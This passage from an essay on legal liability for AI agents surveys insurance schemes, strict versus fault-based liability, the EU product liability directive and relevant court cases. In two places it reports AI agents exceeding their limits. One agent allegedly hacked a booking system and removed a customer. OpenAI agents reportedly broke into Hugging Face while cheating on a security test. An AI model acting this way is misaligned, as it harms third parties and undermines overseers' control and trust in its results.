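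*Law Proofing the Future* favors private insurance that covers people against unexpected harm from AI, much as they already insure against car accidents and medical bills. This would pay the family sooner than a lawsuit. But unless their insurer could recover the money from the developer, the developer would have less reason to prevent another death. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes proposals for a compromise, in which government certification would protect companies from most lawsuits, companies with uncertified systems would face strict liability, and insurance would be compulsory. For systems that act on inferred causes, certification would be only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a family harmed in conditions that nobody tested could be left with no claim.

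### Who would pay for what an agent does

AI agents have made it more urgent to decide whether companies should be strictly liable for what their agents do or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies this as the main dispute. It describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

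Several proposals would hold the person or company that runs an AI agent responsible for what it does. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent like a human agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company can't disown its agent's statements when they don't suit it. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making anyone who runs a model liable for its actions, including individuals who run open models at home. Its author expects this to increase spending on interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

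That seems plausible for a large company that runs its own model, but less so for a small clinic that downloads one. The clinic did not choose the training data and probably couldn't find a false causal link in the weights. The developer had a better chance of finding it, but would pay nothing under this rule unless the clinic could recover the money by contract or in court.

The "canine agentic framework" of Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain draws on medieval English law on animals to classify AI systems by how risky they are and whether somebody answers for them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives a system that prioritizes emergency patients as an example of a "pit bull", which is dangerous but has an owner. Both the hospital and the manufacturer can be liable for it. High-risk agents that nobody controls are "wolves", and Farrar's example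 is the OpenAI agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test. The analogy helps in deciding which systems need close regulation, but not in deciding how a hospital and a manufacturer should divide the cost.

Lawmakers are considering narrower measures. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill from US senator Mark Warner that would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents. Stanciuc reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Altman's proposal would apply directly to model developers, but it would not help a patient harmed by a medical AI system.

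*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. In some cases, US courts have begun to consider whether parties other than the immediate user are liable. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that one court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a recruitment software vendor, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The claimants could therefore sue the vendor as well as the employers.

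The EU directive also covers some model developers, because the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. Free and open-source models released outside any commercial activity are exempt. If a company builds a medical assistant on one of these models, the company is liable under the directive for any defect that came with the model, including a wrongly inferred causal relationship.
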